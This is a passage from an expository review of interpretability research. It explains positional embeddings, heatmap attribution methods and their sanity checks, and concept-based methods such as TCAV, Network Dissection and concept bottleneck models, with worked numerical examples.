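The full score is the sum over all pairs, each with its own *θ*. Position enters only through *s* − *t*, the distance between the tokens, which is what RoPE's designers wanted. But the angles *φ*_q and *φ*_k come from the content of the tokens, and they change the distance at which the contribution is largest:

*s* − *t* = (*φ*_q − *φ*_k)/*θ*.

Suppose *θ* is 10 degrees and *φ*_q is 0. The contribution from a key with an angle of 30 degrees peaks when the key is three places before the query, while the contribution from a key with an angle of 50 degrees peaks at five places before. A token's identity therefore affects the position at which it gets the highest score.

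Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, proposed a change they call PoPE. Each single number *x* in a query or key becomes an arrow with length ln(1 + *e*ˣ), which is always positive, and content no longer affects its angle. The contribution is now

*μ*_q *μ*_k cos((*s* − *t*)*θ* + *δ*),

where the network learns *δ* in training but uses the same value for every token. Content sets the size of the contribution, and position sets the cosine. The form is the same as that of the multiplicative IT neurons, whose responses are a number for the object times a number for its position.

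To test the idea, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues devised a task that requires both kinds of information. The network receives a string of letters, one letter from the string and a shift, and must output the letter at that distance from the given one. In a string ending in "NlCzXu", for example, the letter "z" and a shift of −3 should give "N". Over three training runs, a transformer with RoPE averaged 11 per cent accuracy and one with PoPE averaged 95 per cent. In principle, RoPE could also keep content and position apart if training gave all the keys the same angle and let only their lengths vary. The result suggests that ordinary training does not easily produce such a solution.

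On ordinary text the gains were much smaller. The usual measure is perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the next token better.

| Model size (parameters) | RoPE | PoPE |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 21.55 | 21.33 |
| 253 million | 18.88 | 18.55 |
| 774 million | 15.85 | 15.45 |

PoPE also did better on two music datasets and on human DNA sequences. The clearest practical gain was on long texts. After training on sequences of 1,024 tokens, models with PoPE remained largely stable on sequences ten times as long, while models with RoPE deteriorated badly. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues attribute the deterioration to the angles *φ*, because the shifts they cause in slowly rotating pairs become a problem only at distances absent from training.

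One of their control experiments casts doubt on whether separating content from position explains the gains on ordinary text. They replaced the formula for the arrow's length with a simpler one that sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Content still could not affect the angle, but the advantage over RoPE disappeared, with perplexities of 21.55 and 18.90 for the two smaller models. The formula for the length must therefore matter too. All these models are also very small by current standards.

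Even PoPE does not separate content from position completely, because the score is a sum of many contributions. If one contribution peaks three places before the query and another peaks five places before it, the distance at which a token scores highest depends on which of the two its key is larger in. The letter task requires some of this flexibility, since the shift given in the input has to determine how far away the network attends.

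### More than one object

Each of Rueckl and colleagues' grids and Xie and colleagues' pictures contained a single object. With two objects, a network that represents identity and position completely separately faces the binding problem. It may represent which objects are present and which places are occupied, but not which object is in which place.

Suppose one picture has a circle on the left and a square on the right, and another has them the other way round. If the network represents identity by adding a vector for each object, and location by adding a vector for each place, both pictures give

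identity = circle + square, and location = left + right.

The two pictures are indistinguishable. A network can tell them apart if it multiplies identity by location before adding:

circle × left + square × right, compared with square × left + circle × right.

Separate codes for "what" and "where" are therefore enough for one object but not for two. *A spatial map* calls the binding problem a fundamental challenge in artificial intelligence and proposes constraining it with a spatial map. A convolutional network has such maps in most of its layers. A channel that detects circles is active on the left of its map in one picture and on the right in the other. But many classifiers, such as ResNet-50, average each channel over all positions just before the output. If the circle and the square each produce the same activations on either side, the averages are the same for both pictures.

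Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, need to keep each object paired with its position, because someone may ask what is to the left of the square. A researcher might find that a direction for "circle" and a direction for "left" are both active in such a model, but this wouldn't show that the model represents the circle as being on the left. To test for that, the researcher could swap the circle and the square, which keeps the same shapes and positions in the picture, and look for activity that changes.

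## How heatmaps locate evidence in an image

An ordinary image classifier may have no separate part for position, but a researcher can still ask which region of an image an output depends on. Most heatmap methods take a trained network, an image and one output, usually the score of the predicted class, and return one number for each pixel or patch. Many newer methods build on four published between 2013 and 2016.

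### Gradients and occlusion

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the gradient, which measures how fast a class score changes when a pixel value changes slightly. For images close to the original image *I*₀, the score *S* of class *c* is roughly a weighted sum of the pixel values:

*S*_c(*I*) ≈ *w* · *I* + *b*, where *w* = ∂*S*_c/∂*I* at *I*₀.

A single backward pass through the network gives all the weights. Each pixel of a colour image has three, for red, green and blue, and the heatmap keeps only the largest, ignoring its sign:

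*M*_ij = max(|*w*_red|, |*w*_green|, |*w*_blue|) at the pixel in row *i* and column *j*.

A pixel with the weights 0.2, −0.9 and 0.1 therefore gets a score of 0.9. A reader of the heatmap cannot tell that the score came from green, or that more green would make the class less likely.

Occlusion tests larger changes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The importance of a position is the drop in that probability:

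importance = *p*(class | original image) − *p*(class | image with the square at that position).

One image showed a Pomeranian with a tennis ball. When the square covered the dog's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply and "tennis ball" became the most probable label. Occlusion doesn't require access to the network's internals, but the network has to process a new image for every position of the square.

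### Grad-CAM by hand

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, works on the channels of a late layer instead of the pixels. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, chose the last convolutional layer because its channels respond to complex features, such as parts of objects, and still form maps of the image. Let *A*ᵏ_ij be the activation of channel *k* in row *i* and column *j*, and let *y* be the class score. The first step gives each channel a weight by averaging its gradients over all *Z* positions:

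*α*_k = (1/*Z*) Σ_ij ∂*y*/∂*A*ᵏ_ij.

The second step multiplies each channel's map by its weight, adds the maps together and replaces negative totals with zero:

heatmap_ij = max(0, Σ_k *α*_k *A*ᵏ_ij).

Suppose the layer has only four positions and two channels, one for red patches and one for curved edges.

| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red: activation | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
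| Red: gradient | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Curve: activation | 0 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Curve: gradient | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Red: activation × 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Curve: activation × 1 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Heatmap | 6 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

The weights are the average gradients, which are 2 for the red channel and 1 for the curve channel. Before the last row, the calculation shows that red matters at the top left and a curve at the top right. The addition in the last row gives both positions a 6, so the heatmap doesn't distinguish them.

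The example also contains a different kind of error. At the top right, the curve channel's gradient is 0, so a small change in its activation there would not affect the class score. The heatmap still has a 6 there because Grad-CAM uses the channel's average gradient. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient would give heatmap values of 9, 0, 3 and 1. This error cannot arise in ResNet-50, because the network averages each channel just before the output, so every position in a channel has the same gradient.

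### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start from the class score and divide it up layer by layer until every pixel has a share, which they call its relevance. If unit *k* has relevance *R*_k, the unit *i* that feeds into it receives

*R*_i←k = *R*_k × *a*_i*w*_ik / Σ_h *a*_h*w*_hk,

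where *a*_i is the activation of unit *i*, *w*_ik is the weight of its connection to *k*, and the sum covers all the units that feed into *k*. For example, suppose *k* has a relevance of 10 and its three inputs contribute 4, 2 and −1 to its activation. The contributions add up to 5, so the inputs receive 8, 4 and −2. These shares again add up to 10. This property, conservation, means that the pixel values in the finished heatmap add up to the class score.

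A unit usually feeds into many others, and its relevance is the sum of the relevance it receives back from them. This sum merges the channels, as the sum in Grad-CAM does.

A rule can conserve relevance and still divide it badly among the inputs. Bach and colleagues describe such a rule for a simple linear classifier. It gives every input the same sign as the prediction, even inputs that count against it. They define the method by a set of constraints, which several different rules can satisfy.

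Transformers need additional rules because attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the image. The AttnLRP method supplied these rules for the original vision transformer, but not for later designs that limit attention to small windows or merge patches between layers. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani et al., 2026) covers many of these designs by reducing them to four types of operation, each with one rule that conserves relevance. In tests on five such networks, the older rules made relevance either fall to exactly zero deep in the network or grow to several times its original total.

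### What the location is relative to

A heatmap depends on the output a researcher chooses to explain. In the Grad-CAM example, the weights for a second class might be 2 and −1. The totals would be 6, −6, 1 and −1, and the heatmap values would be 6, 0, 1 and 0. The top right, which tied for the highest value for the first class, would now be 0, even though the image and the activations are the same. Selvaraju and colleagues show this with a photograph of a cat and a dog, in which Grad-CAM highlights only the cat for "tiger cat" and only the dog for "boxer". Asking "where?" therefore involves specifying one kind of "what", the class, but not the feature that led the network to it.

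Replacing negative totals with zero also hides evidence against the class. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) describes a method for transformers that keeps evidence both for and against the class.

Attention rollout, another method for transformers, does not use a class score at all. It combines the attention matrices *A* of successive layers, each averaged over the layer's attention heads:

*R*_L = ½(*A*_L + *I*) *R*_L−1,

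where *I* is the identity matrix, which accounts for the connections that carry information past the attention step. The heatmap is one row of the final matrix and is the same for every class. It shows roughly how information could flow from each patch to the output, so it cannot separate evidence for "cat" from evidence for "dog".

Several methods also need a reference for absence. To say that a region matters is to compare the image with one that lacks whatever is there, and someone has to decide what that second image looks like. Zeiler and Fergus used grey. Integrated Gradients, a popular relative of the input gradient, uses a complete reference image *x*′, or baseline, and averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline to the actual image *x*:

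IG_i = (*x*_i − *x*′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*_i d*α*.

Suppose a class score is 1 − *x*, where *x* is the brightness of a single pixel from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the pixel is black. With a white baseline, the pixel's attribution is (0 − 1) × (−1) = 1, the whole score. With a black baseline, it is (0 − 0) × (−1) = 0, even though the score depends only on the pixel's darkness. A black baseline would also give zero attribution to black pixels in the Northern Flicker's eye, however much they mattered to the label. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) calls this baseline blindness and replaces the black image with random noise.

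The choice of baseline can considerably affect the quality of a heatmap. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026), standard Integrated Gradients scored 0.156 on 500 images with a black or zero baseline, 0.272 with an average image and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the input, where higher is better. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that with a zero baseline, the first part of the line from baseline to input passes through images unlike any in the training data, where the network's gradients are unreliable. For medical scans, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) recommends using a healthy version of the same scan, because a blank image shows no disease but doesn't represent a healthy patient.

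Methods without an explicit baseline can still rely on an implicit one. Bach and colleagues measure relevance from the point where the classifier is most uncertain. Grad-CAM multiplies by the activation, which treats zero activation as absence. The plain gradient needs no reference, but it measures the effect of a tiny change rather than the effect of removing something.

### Whether a heatmap falls on the object

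The most common check on a heatmap is whether it highlights the object named by the label. In the Pointing Game, a heatmap scores a hit if its highest point falls on the object. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) used this test, with a box around the object as the target, to compare 13 methods on eight networks using the same 1,000 images. For some of the methods, it also reported the share of the heatmap that lies within the object's exact outline, which is a stricter measure. Grad-CAM's results depended heavily on the measure and the network.

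| Network | Pointing Game hits | Share within the outline |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 (original vision transformer) | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Swin-B (attention within windows) | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| EfficientViT-B2 (linear attention) | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Random heatmap | 0.61 | 0.18 |

A method can get a perfect score in the Pointing Game with only half of its heatmap on the object. No method tested on the stricter measure exceeded 0.60 on any network. The ranking of methods also varied considerably between networks. The average correlation between rankings was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings, and the correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was only 0.17. Much of the older evidence about heatmaps comes from convolutional networks, so it may not hold for transformers.

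The two 2026 papers disagree about why Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT. According to the HiLRP paper, linear attention leaves no final map of the image for Grad-CAM to use. The benchmark paper reports that there is a 7-by-7 map, but that its activations are unusually even across the image. The second explanation is more convincing because the benchmark researchers checked the map's size and measured how much its activations varied.

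Large, central objects make the Pointing Game too easy. In their HiLRP work, Nishankar and colleagues found that even a fixed blob placed at the center of every image scored near the maximum. Heatmaps whose total relevance had collapsed to zero also passed, since their highest point can still fall on the object.

A more basic objection is that any test of this kind assumes the network relies on the object, which is often what the researcher wants to find out. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) imagine a network that recognises a baseball bat from the presence of a hitter and a glove. A correct heatmap for this network would miss the bat and fail the test.

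### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested heatmaps without assuming which region was correct (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, from the output back. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its heatmaps should look very different from the trained network's. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 per cent of them, then compared their heatmaps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

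Heatmaps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, produced almost the same heatmap no matter how many layers were randomized. Its heatmaps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes without using a trained network. Selvaraju and colleagues had already noticed that it gave nearly identical heatmaps for the cat and the dog.

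A bird remained visible in the Integrated Gradients heatmap after several blocks of layers were randomised, but the pattern of positive and negative values disappeared almost immediately. Someone looking only at the heatmap's brightness could mistake an untrained network for a trained one.

These tests can rule out a method, but passing them doesn't show that the method highlights the correct locations. The plain gradient passed but did badly when Kim and colleagues tested it on networks whose reasoning they knew.

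### Networks with known reasoning

Kim and colleagues generated 64-by-64-pixel images with up to three white objects on a black background: a letter (A or B), a large box and a small box. They chose the labels so that a network had to learn a particular rule, then checked on new images that the network had learned it. Two rules were simple, such as "yes if the large box is present". Five were complex, such as "yes if both boxes are present" or a rule in which one box determined whether the other box or the letter mattered. They counted a heatmap as successful if more than half of its total fell on the relevant objects.

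Most methods, including Integrated Gradients and several forms of relevance propagation, passed on average on the simple rules. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation were among those that failed. Adding an irrelevant object to the image shifted part of the heatmap towards that object, even though the rule was the same.

Every method did worse on the complex rules. Only a form of relevance propagation passed on every relevant combination of objects for any of the five rules, and it did so only for the rule that required both boxes. Integrated Gradients highlighted essentially every object whatever the rule, so a user could not have worked out which rule the network followed. Results were even worse when the researchers replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums.

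Some of these images have no correct location for the heatmap to highlight. If the rule requires both boxes and the small one is missing, the network answers "no" because of that absence. Kim and colleagues therefore list no target object for such cases.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, ran a similar test on photographs of cats and dogs. They trained one group of networks on images with a translucent watermark on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats. They trained other networks on images in which half of each species had the watermark, or on images without any. The first group used the watermark as a clue. Their score on a standard measure, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the species.

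All five attribution methods highlighted the watermark in all three groups, including the networks trained without watermarks. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45 per cent of the variation in how strongly the methods highlighted that area, while whether the watermark had been a clue in training explained at most 3 per cent. A researcher who finds a highlighted watermark therefore has little reason to conclude that the network learned to rely on it. The study did not include Grad-CAM or the plain gradient, and it ignored the signs of the values, which Adebayo and colleagues had found were the part most sensitive to training.

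It isn't always a mistake to highlight something uninformative. Suppose one pixel contains signal + noise and another contains only the noise. The best classifier subtracts the second from the first:

(signal + noise) − noise = signal.

The second pixel alone carries no information about the class, but the output depends on it. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) treats such "suppressor" variables as false positives and proposes a way to reduce the attribution they receive. Treating them as false positives is reasonable for someone looking for signs of a disease in a scan, but not for someone who wants to know which pixels the network uses. In Clark and colleagues' second group, a network might have used the watermark as a suppressor, subtracting it from the image of the animal underneath. That cannot explain the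 result for networks trained without watermarks.

### Why some heatmaps cannot be trusted in principle

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large family of methods can be no better than guessing at certain questions. Their theorems cover methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the attributions add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline. Linearity means that if the features don't interact, each one gets the attribution it would get alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, another widely used method, have both properties.

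Two networks, each with a single input, show the problem. The baseline is 0 and the actual input is 1. In network A, the output equals the input. In network B, the output rises from 0 to 2 as the input goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls steadily, passing through 1 when the input is 1. Both outputs are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual input, so completeness requires an attribution of 1 for both. Yet increasing the input slightly above 1 raises A's output and lowers B's.

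The general theorem applies to any class of networks flexible enough to behave one way near the actual image and another way farther off. For a user who has only the attribution and wants to distinguish two kinds of local behaviour,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Sensitivity and specificity are the worst-case rates at which the user correctly recognises each kind. If the user is guaranteed to recognise one kind at least 90 per cent of the time, the guaranteed rate for the other is at most 10 per cent, which tossing a weighted coin would match. In particular, an attribution of zero does not establish that the output is insensitive to a feature.

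Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on three sets of images. Every method they tried performed close to random guessing, including the plain gradient, which their theorems do not cover. But they tested single pixels, whereas people usually read a heatmap by region, which may be easier to get right. They recommend testing a feature directly by changing it and running the network again. For ten pixels and a network whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a small dependence more than 90 per cent of the time, without false alarms.

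### The right place without the feature

In these tests, heatmaps mostly fail to locate the evidence in the input. A heatmap that highlights an irrelevant letter, or a watermark the network never learned to use, is wrong about "where" the evidence is. This is a reason to look for better methods or to query the network directly. It isn't evidence that "what" is a separate question, because an incorrect location doesn't show what information a correct one would leave out.

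Even a correct heatmap gives only a total for each position, which is evidence that what the network detects is a separate question from where it detects it. More accurate gradients would not reveal which channels contributed to that total, so Achtibat and colleagues split the heatmap by channel.

Zeiler and Fergus found that, in real images, the most active channel can respond to a different region from the one that most affects the classification. In a picture of a car, the strongest channel in the top convolutional layer responded to the text on the car, but covering the wheel reduced the probability of the correct label most. In another picture, the strongest channel responded to people's faces, while the classification depended on a dog. Finding the important region would not have revealed which channels responded to it, either.

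Location can still narrow down which feature the network used, sometimes to a single candidate. If a correct heatmap highlights a plain white box on a black background, the network could have recognised little other than the box. But the Northern Flicker's head has several candidate features in the same few pixels, so a reader needs another way to find out which of them the network used.

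## How concept-based methods say what a network represents

When a heatmap highlights the Northern Flicker's head, a researcher can then ask whether red, stripes, or roundness affects the network's score for that label. Answering this requires a part of the network's activity that represents the feature. Researchers can learn this representation from example pictures, use an algorithm to find candidates and name them afterwards, or label the network's channels one by one.

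### Testing a concept chosen in advance

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). Suppose a user wants to know whether stripes matter to the label "zebra". The user collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures, runs both sets through the network and records the activations in one layer. The user then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector, *v*, is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped examples.

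The next step measures how the zebra score changes when an image's activations move slightly in that direction. This is the directional derivative,

*S*(*x*) = ∇*h*(*x*) · *v*,

where ∇*h*(*x*) lists the gradients of the zebra score with respect to the layer's activations for image *x*. The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which *S* is positive. For example, take a layer with two units and a stripes vector of (0.6, 0.8).

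| Zebra image | Gradients | *S* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| 2 | (1, −0.5) | 0.2 |
| 3 | (−1, 2) | 1.0 |
| 4 | (1, −2) | −1.0 |

Three of the four values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. Image 2 counts as much as image 1, although its derivative is a tenth of the size.

Any two sets of pictures produce a vector, even if both are random, so Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. They found that stripes mattered for zebras, red for fire engines and arms for dumbbells. They also tested TCAV on networks trained with captions, some of them wrong, written into the photographs. A network that relies on the captions should do badly without them, and the TCAV scores for "caption" and "image" closely matched how the networks performed when the researchers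 removed the captions.

The score describes a class rather than an individual image. Each image has its own derivative, but that number predicts how the network's output would change if the activations became more stripe-like, so it can be positive even for a zebra whose stripes are hidden behind a wall. Because it is a single number for the whole image, it also doesn't indicate which region contains the stripes.

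The answer can also depend on the layer. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, trained a network on generated pictures of coloured, textured shapes. For the class "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next, even though a classifier could recognise the shapes in every layer with over 93 per cent accuracy. Complete disagreement between layers was rare, but someone who tests only one layer would miss it.

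### Finding directions without labels

TCAV can only test concepts that someone thinks of. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) describes ACE, which cuts the images of one class into segments and groups the segments that produce similar activations. For police vans, asphalt forms a group because it appears in almost every picture, while ACE discards a patch of grass that appears in only one. ACE then ranks the groups by their TCAV scores.

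ACE and its successors solve versions of the same problem, as Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) show in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*. Let each row of a matrix *A* hold the activations for one image or piece of an image. The algorithm looks for a set of concept directions *V* and a table of amounts *U* such that

*A* ≈ *UV*ᵀ.

Suppose the direction for grass is (1, 2, 0) and the direction for fur is (0, 1, 3). A patch with the activations (2, 5, 3) contains 2 units of grass and 1 of fur. Clustering, which ACE uses, would assign this patch to a single concept. Principal component analysis (PCA) allows mixtures but requires the directions to be at right angles. Non-negative matrix factorization also allows mixtures but uses no negative numbers, so concepts cannot cancel each other out.

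Fel, Boutin and colleagues compared the three methods on ten classes of photographs. Reconstruction error measures how much of the activations a method fails to reproduce, and instability measures how much the concepts change when the method uses different subsets of the images. These are the results for ResNet-50.

| Method | Reconstruction error | Instability |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.38 |
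| Clustering | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Non-negative factorization | 0.57 | 0.14 |

PCA reproduces the activations best but finds the least stable concepts. The concepts a user sees therefore depend partly on the constraint the researcher chose.

A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that solves the same problem with a much longer list of concepts, usually called features. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) describes a common version. An encoder turns the layer's activations into a much longer list of feature values, a filter keeps the *k* largest and sets the rest to zero, and a decoder rebuilds the activations from what remains. Because only a few features can be active at once, researchers hope each will respond to something specific enough to name. Much of the recent work applies sparse autoencoders to language models.

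Unlike TCAV, these methods estimate how much of each concept is present in a single image. But a large amount of grass may have no effect on the label, so a second calculation has to estimate each concept's importance. The algorithm also doesn't name the concepts, so someone has to look at the images with the most of each concept and decide what they have in common.

### Naming single units

Network Dissection uses location to work out identity. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled images in which people had outlined objects, parts and materials, and generated a colour label for every pixel. The collection covers more than a thousand concepts. For each channel, the method marks the positions where activation is in the top 0.5 per cent for that channel across the whole collection. It then compares the marked area with the area that each concept covers:

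IoU = area in both / area in either.

IoU stands for intersection over union. If a channel marks 100 pixels, lamps cover 150 and the two areas share 50, the IoU is 50/200, or 0.25. The channel gets the label with the highest IoU, if that IoU exceeds 0.04. This threshold is so low that if the channel and the lamps each covered 100 pixels, an overlap of 8 would be enough.

Bau and colleagues asked people whether the method's labels described the image patches that activated each channel most. Among channels that people could interpret, they accepted 71 per cent of the method's labels in the last convolutional layer of one network, compared with 91 per cent of labels written by other people, but only 37 per cent of the method's labels in the first layer. The method labelled one channel "crosswalk", while a person labelled it "horizontal lines". Both labels fit the same places in the images,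 so knowing where a channel is active isn't enough to determine which feature it detects.

The label does not record where in an image the channel responds. Bau and colleagues dropped distinctions such as "left" and "top" when they merged their sources, and they calculated each IoU over the whole collection. A channel that responded to every lamp in the left half of an image and to none in the right half could still have an IoU of about 0.5 and receive the label "lamp".

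They also tested whether single channels match concepts better than arbitrary directions do. They replaced the 256 channels of a layer with 256 random mixtures of those channels. The mixtures preserved all the information, so the rest of the network could be adjusted to classify exactly as before, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80 per cent. A layer can therefore contain the same information with or without single units that people can name.

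Network Dissection can show where in an image the "lamp" channel is active, but not whether the channel affected the prediction. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) makes this objection and points out that overlap alone doesn't reveal whether removing the unit would impair the network's handling of lamps.

### How reliable the labels are

The measure used to compare a unit with a concept can favour the wrong label. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds only to pets. Suppose the neuron is tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, two wild animals and a car. A score based on the share of activating pictures that show the concept would rate "animal" as highly as "pet", because every pet is an animal. A score based on the share of the concept's pictures that activate the neuron would rate "dog" as highly as "pet",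 because every dog activates it. IoU gives "pet" the highest score, 1, compared with 0.67 for "dog" and 0.6 for "animal".

Labels also vary with the test images. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated how far a measured match can be from the true one. If the measure is simple accuracy, then with *N* candidate labels and *n* images, every measured match is within

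√(ln(2*N*/*δ*) / 2*n*)

of its true value, except with probability *δ*. For 1,000 labels, 10,000 images and a 5 per cent chance of failure, this margin is 0.023. For IoU, *n* counts only the images in which the neuron is active or the concept is present. If there are 500 of these, the margin grows to 0.10, so labels for rare concepts are much less certain.

Yan and colleagues also labelled neurons in ResNet-50 repeatedly, using a random resample of the images each time. Network Dissection gave steadier and more concrete labels than CLIP-Dissect, a later method that uses a model trained on pictures and text and needs no outlined regions. CLIP-Dissect produced labels such as "fostering" and "bibliographic", though it sometimes found a concept that Network Dissection missed. Yan and colleagues suggest that Network Dissection may be steadier because it uses location. That is plausible, but the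 methods also obtain their labels differently, and the experiment did not separate these explanations.

Language models now write most of the labels for sparse autoencoder features. In *C²R* (2026), one model described each feature from 15 samples of text, and another used the description to predict whether the feature would be active on 15 new samples. This procedure can catch a description that is simply wrong, but it is less likely to catch feature absorption, in which a feature seems to follow a concept but fails to activate on arbitrary exceptions, which activate a different feature instead. A "dog" feature might respond to every breed except poodles, and its label would pass unless the samples mentioned poodles. *DECODE* (2026) notes that tests of one feature at a time miss the problem because each feature looks coherent on its own.

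A label that perfectly predicts when a feature is active may still not describe what the feature does in the network. According to *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a feature may predict the sentiment of a text, help a researcher steer the model's sentiment, or contribute to the model's own judgement of sentiment, and each claim needs a different test. The survey also recommends controls with randomised autoencoders and randomised models. If the features from these controls look just as meaningful, a readable label is poor evidence of what the model has learned.

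### Location inside a concept

TCAV does not specify location explicitly, but the example pictures can introduce it. Before training the classifier, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues flatten the layer's activations into a single list, with a separate entry for every channel at every position. The concept vector therefore has separate weights for each part of the image.

Suppose a layer has one stripe-detecting channel and two positions, left and right. If all the example pictures have stripes on the left, the concept vector is (1, 0), and if all have them on the right, it is (0, 1). For a class that depends only on stripes on the left, with gradients (2, 0), the directional derivative is 2 with the first vector and 0 with the second. Both vectors are labeled "striped", but stripes appear to matter to the class only when the test uses the first.

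Nicolson and colleagues found this effect in trained networks. They measured the length of the concept vector's part at each position and found it was greatest roughly where the concept had been in the example pictures. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the vectors for "striped" and "striped left" had high TCAV scores, but the score for "striped right" often did not differ significantly from that of a random vector. Researchers can use this effect to find out whether a class depends on a concept's position.

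Nicolson and colleagues found that single vectors for "striped" still had uneven weights across the image even when the example pictures varied the position. The pattern differed for each set of random pictures, and the unevenness disappeared only after averaging over many vectors.

Researchers disagree about whether matrix factorization has a similar problem. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, factorize the activations at single positions of a layer. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) object in *CRAFT* that this makes grass at the top of an image a different concept from grass at the bottom. They instead average the activations of each image crop over all positions, then factorize the averages. Their method can also draw a heatmap for each concept.

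The earlier method, by Zhang and colleagues, puts the activations from every position into one table and finds a single set of channel directions for all of them. Grass that produces the same activations at the top and bottom of an image therefore gets the same concept in both places, so the objection doesn't follow from the method's design. Grass could still become two concepts if the network responds to it differently in the two places, because of padding at the edges or because grass near the top usually has different surroundings. The split would then reflect a real difference in the network's responses, which averaging over positions would hide.

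### Predicting a concept from the wrong region

Some networks have named concepts built in. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes a network that first predicts a list of concepts, such as wing colour, and then computes its label from those predictions alone. Users can read and correct these predictions. But a prediction named "wing colour" is informative about the network's reasoning only if it depends on the wing.

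In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) used heatmaps to examine concept bottleneck models trained on photographs of birds. The heatmaps for "wing pattern" covered the entire bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) found that the bird's eye was important to seemingly unrelated concepts. Margeloiu and colleagues acknowledge that the heatmap methods may be at fault. They used the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, both of which have failed tests on networks with known reasoning.

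In another experiment, which did not use heatmaps, they trained networks to grade arthritis from knee X-rays. The first half of each network reduced the X-ray to one number meant to represent a single concept, and the second half predicted the grade from that number. Such a network should do no better than a model given the concept's true value. But when they trained both halves together, the network did better for all ten concepts, with an error of 0.44 against 0.80 in one case. The number must have contained other information about the grade.

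In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) tested location directly by covering parts of the image. They compared how much a concept's prediction changed, on a scale from 0 to 1, when they covered the concept's own region with how much it changed when they covered an unrelated concept's region.

| Images | Own region hidden | Unrelated region hidden |
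|---|---|---|
| Generated triangles and squares | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Everyday scenes | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Birds | 0.113 | 0.107 |

For birds, hiding one region rather than another made almost no difference to the predictions. In one example, the network still predicted the colour of a hidden tail, presumably from the head or body. In the generated images, where the shape on one side gives no information about the shape on the other, predictions depended mostly on the region containing the relevant shape.

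Raman and colleagues also searched for the most damaging change to the pixels outside a concept's region. Even in the generated images, such changes moved the predictions by at least 0.4 on average, and by close to 1 in the deepest networks. The concepts in these images were uncorrelated, so correlations between them can't explain this. But the altered pixels need not resemble any real image. Together with the masking results, this suggests that the networks normally use the right region for these shapes, but that training doesn't prevent other pixels from affecting their predictions.

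### Faulty data or a real entanglement

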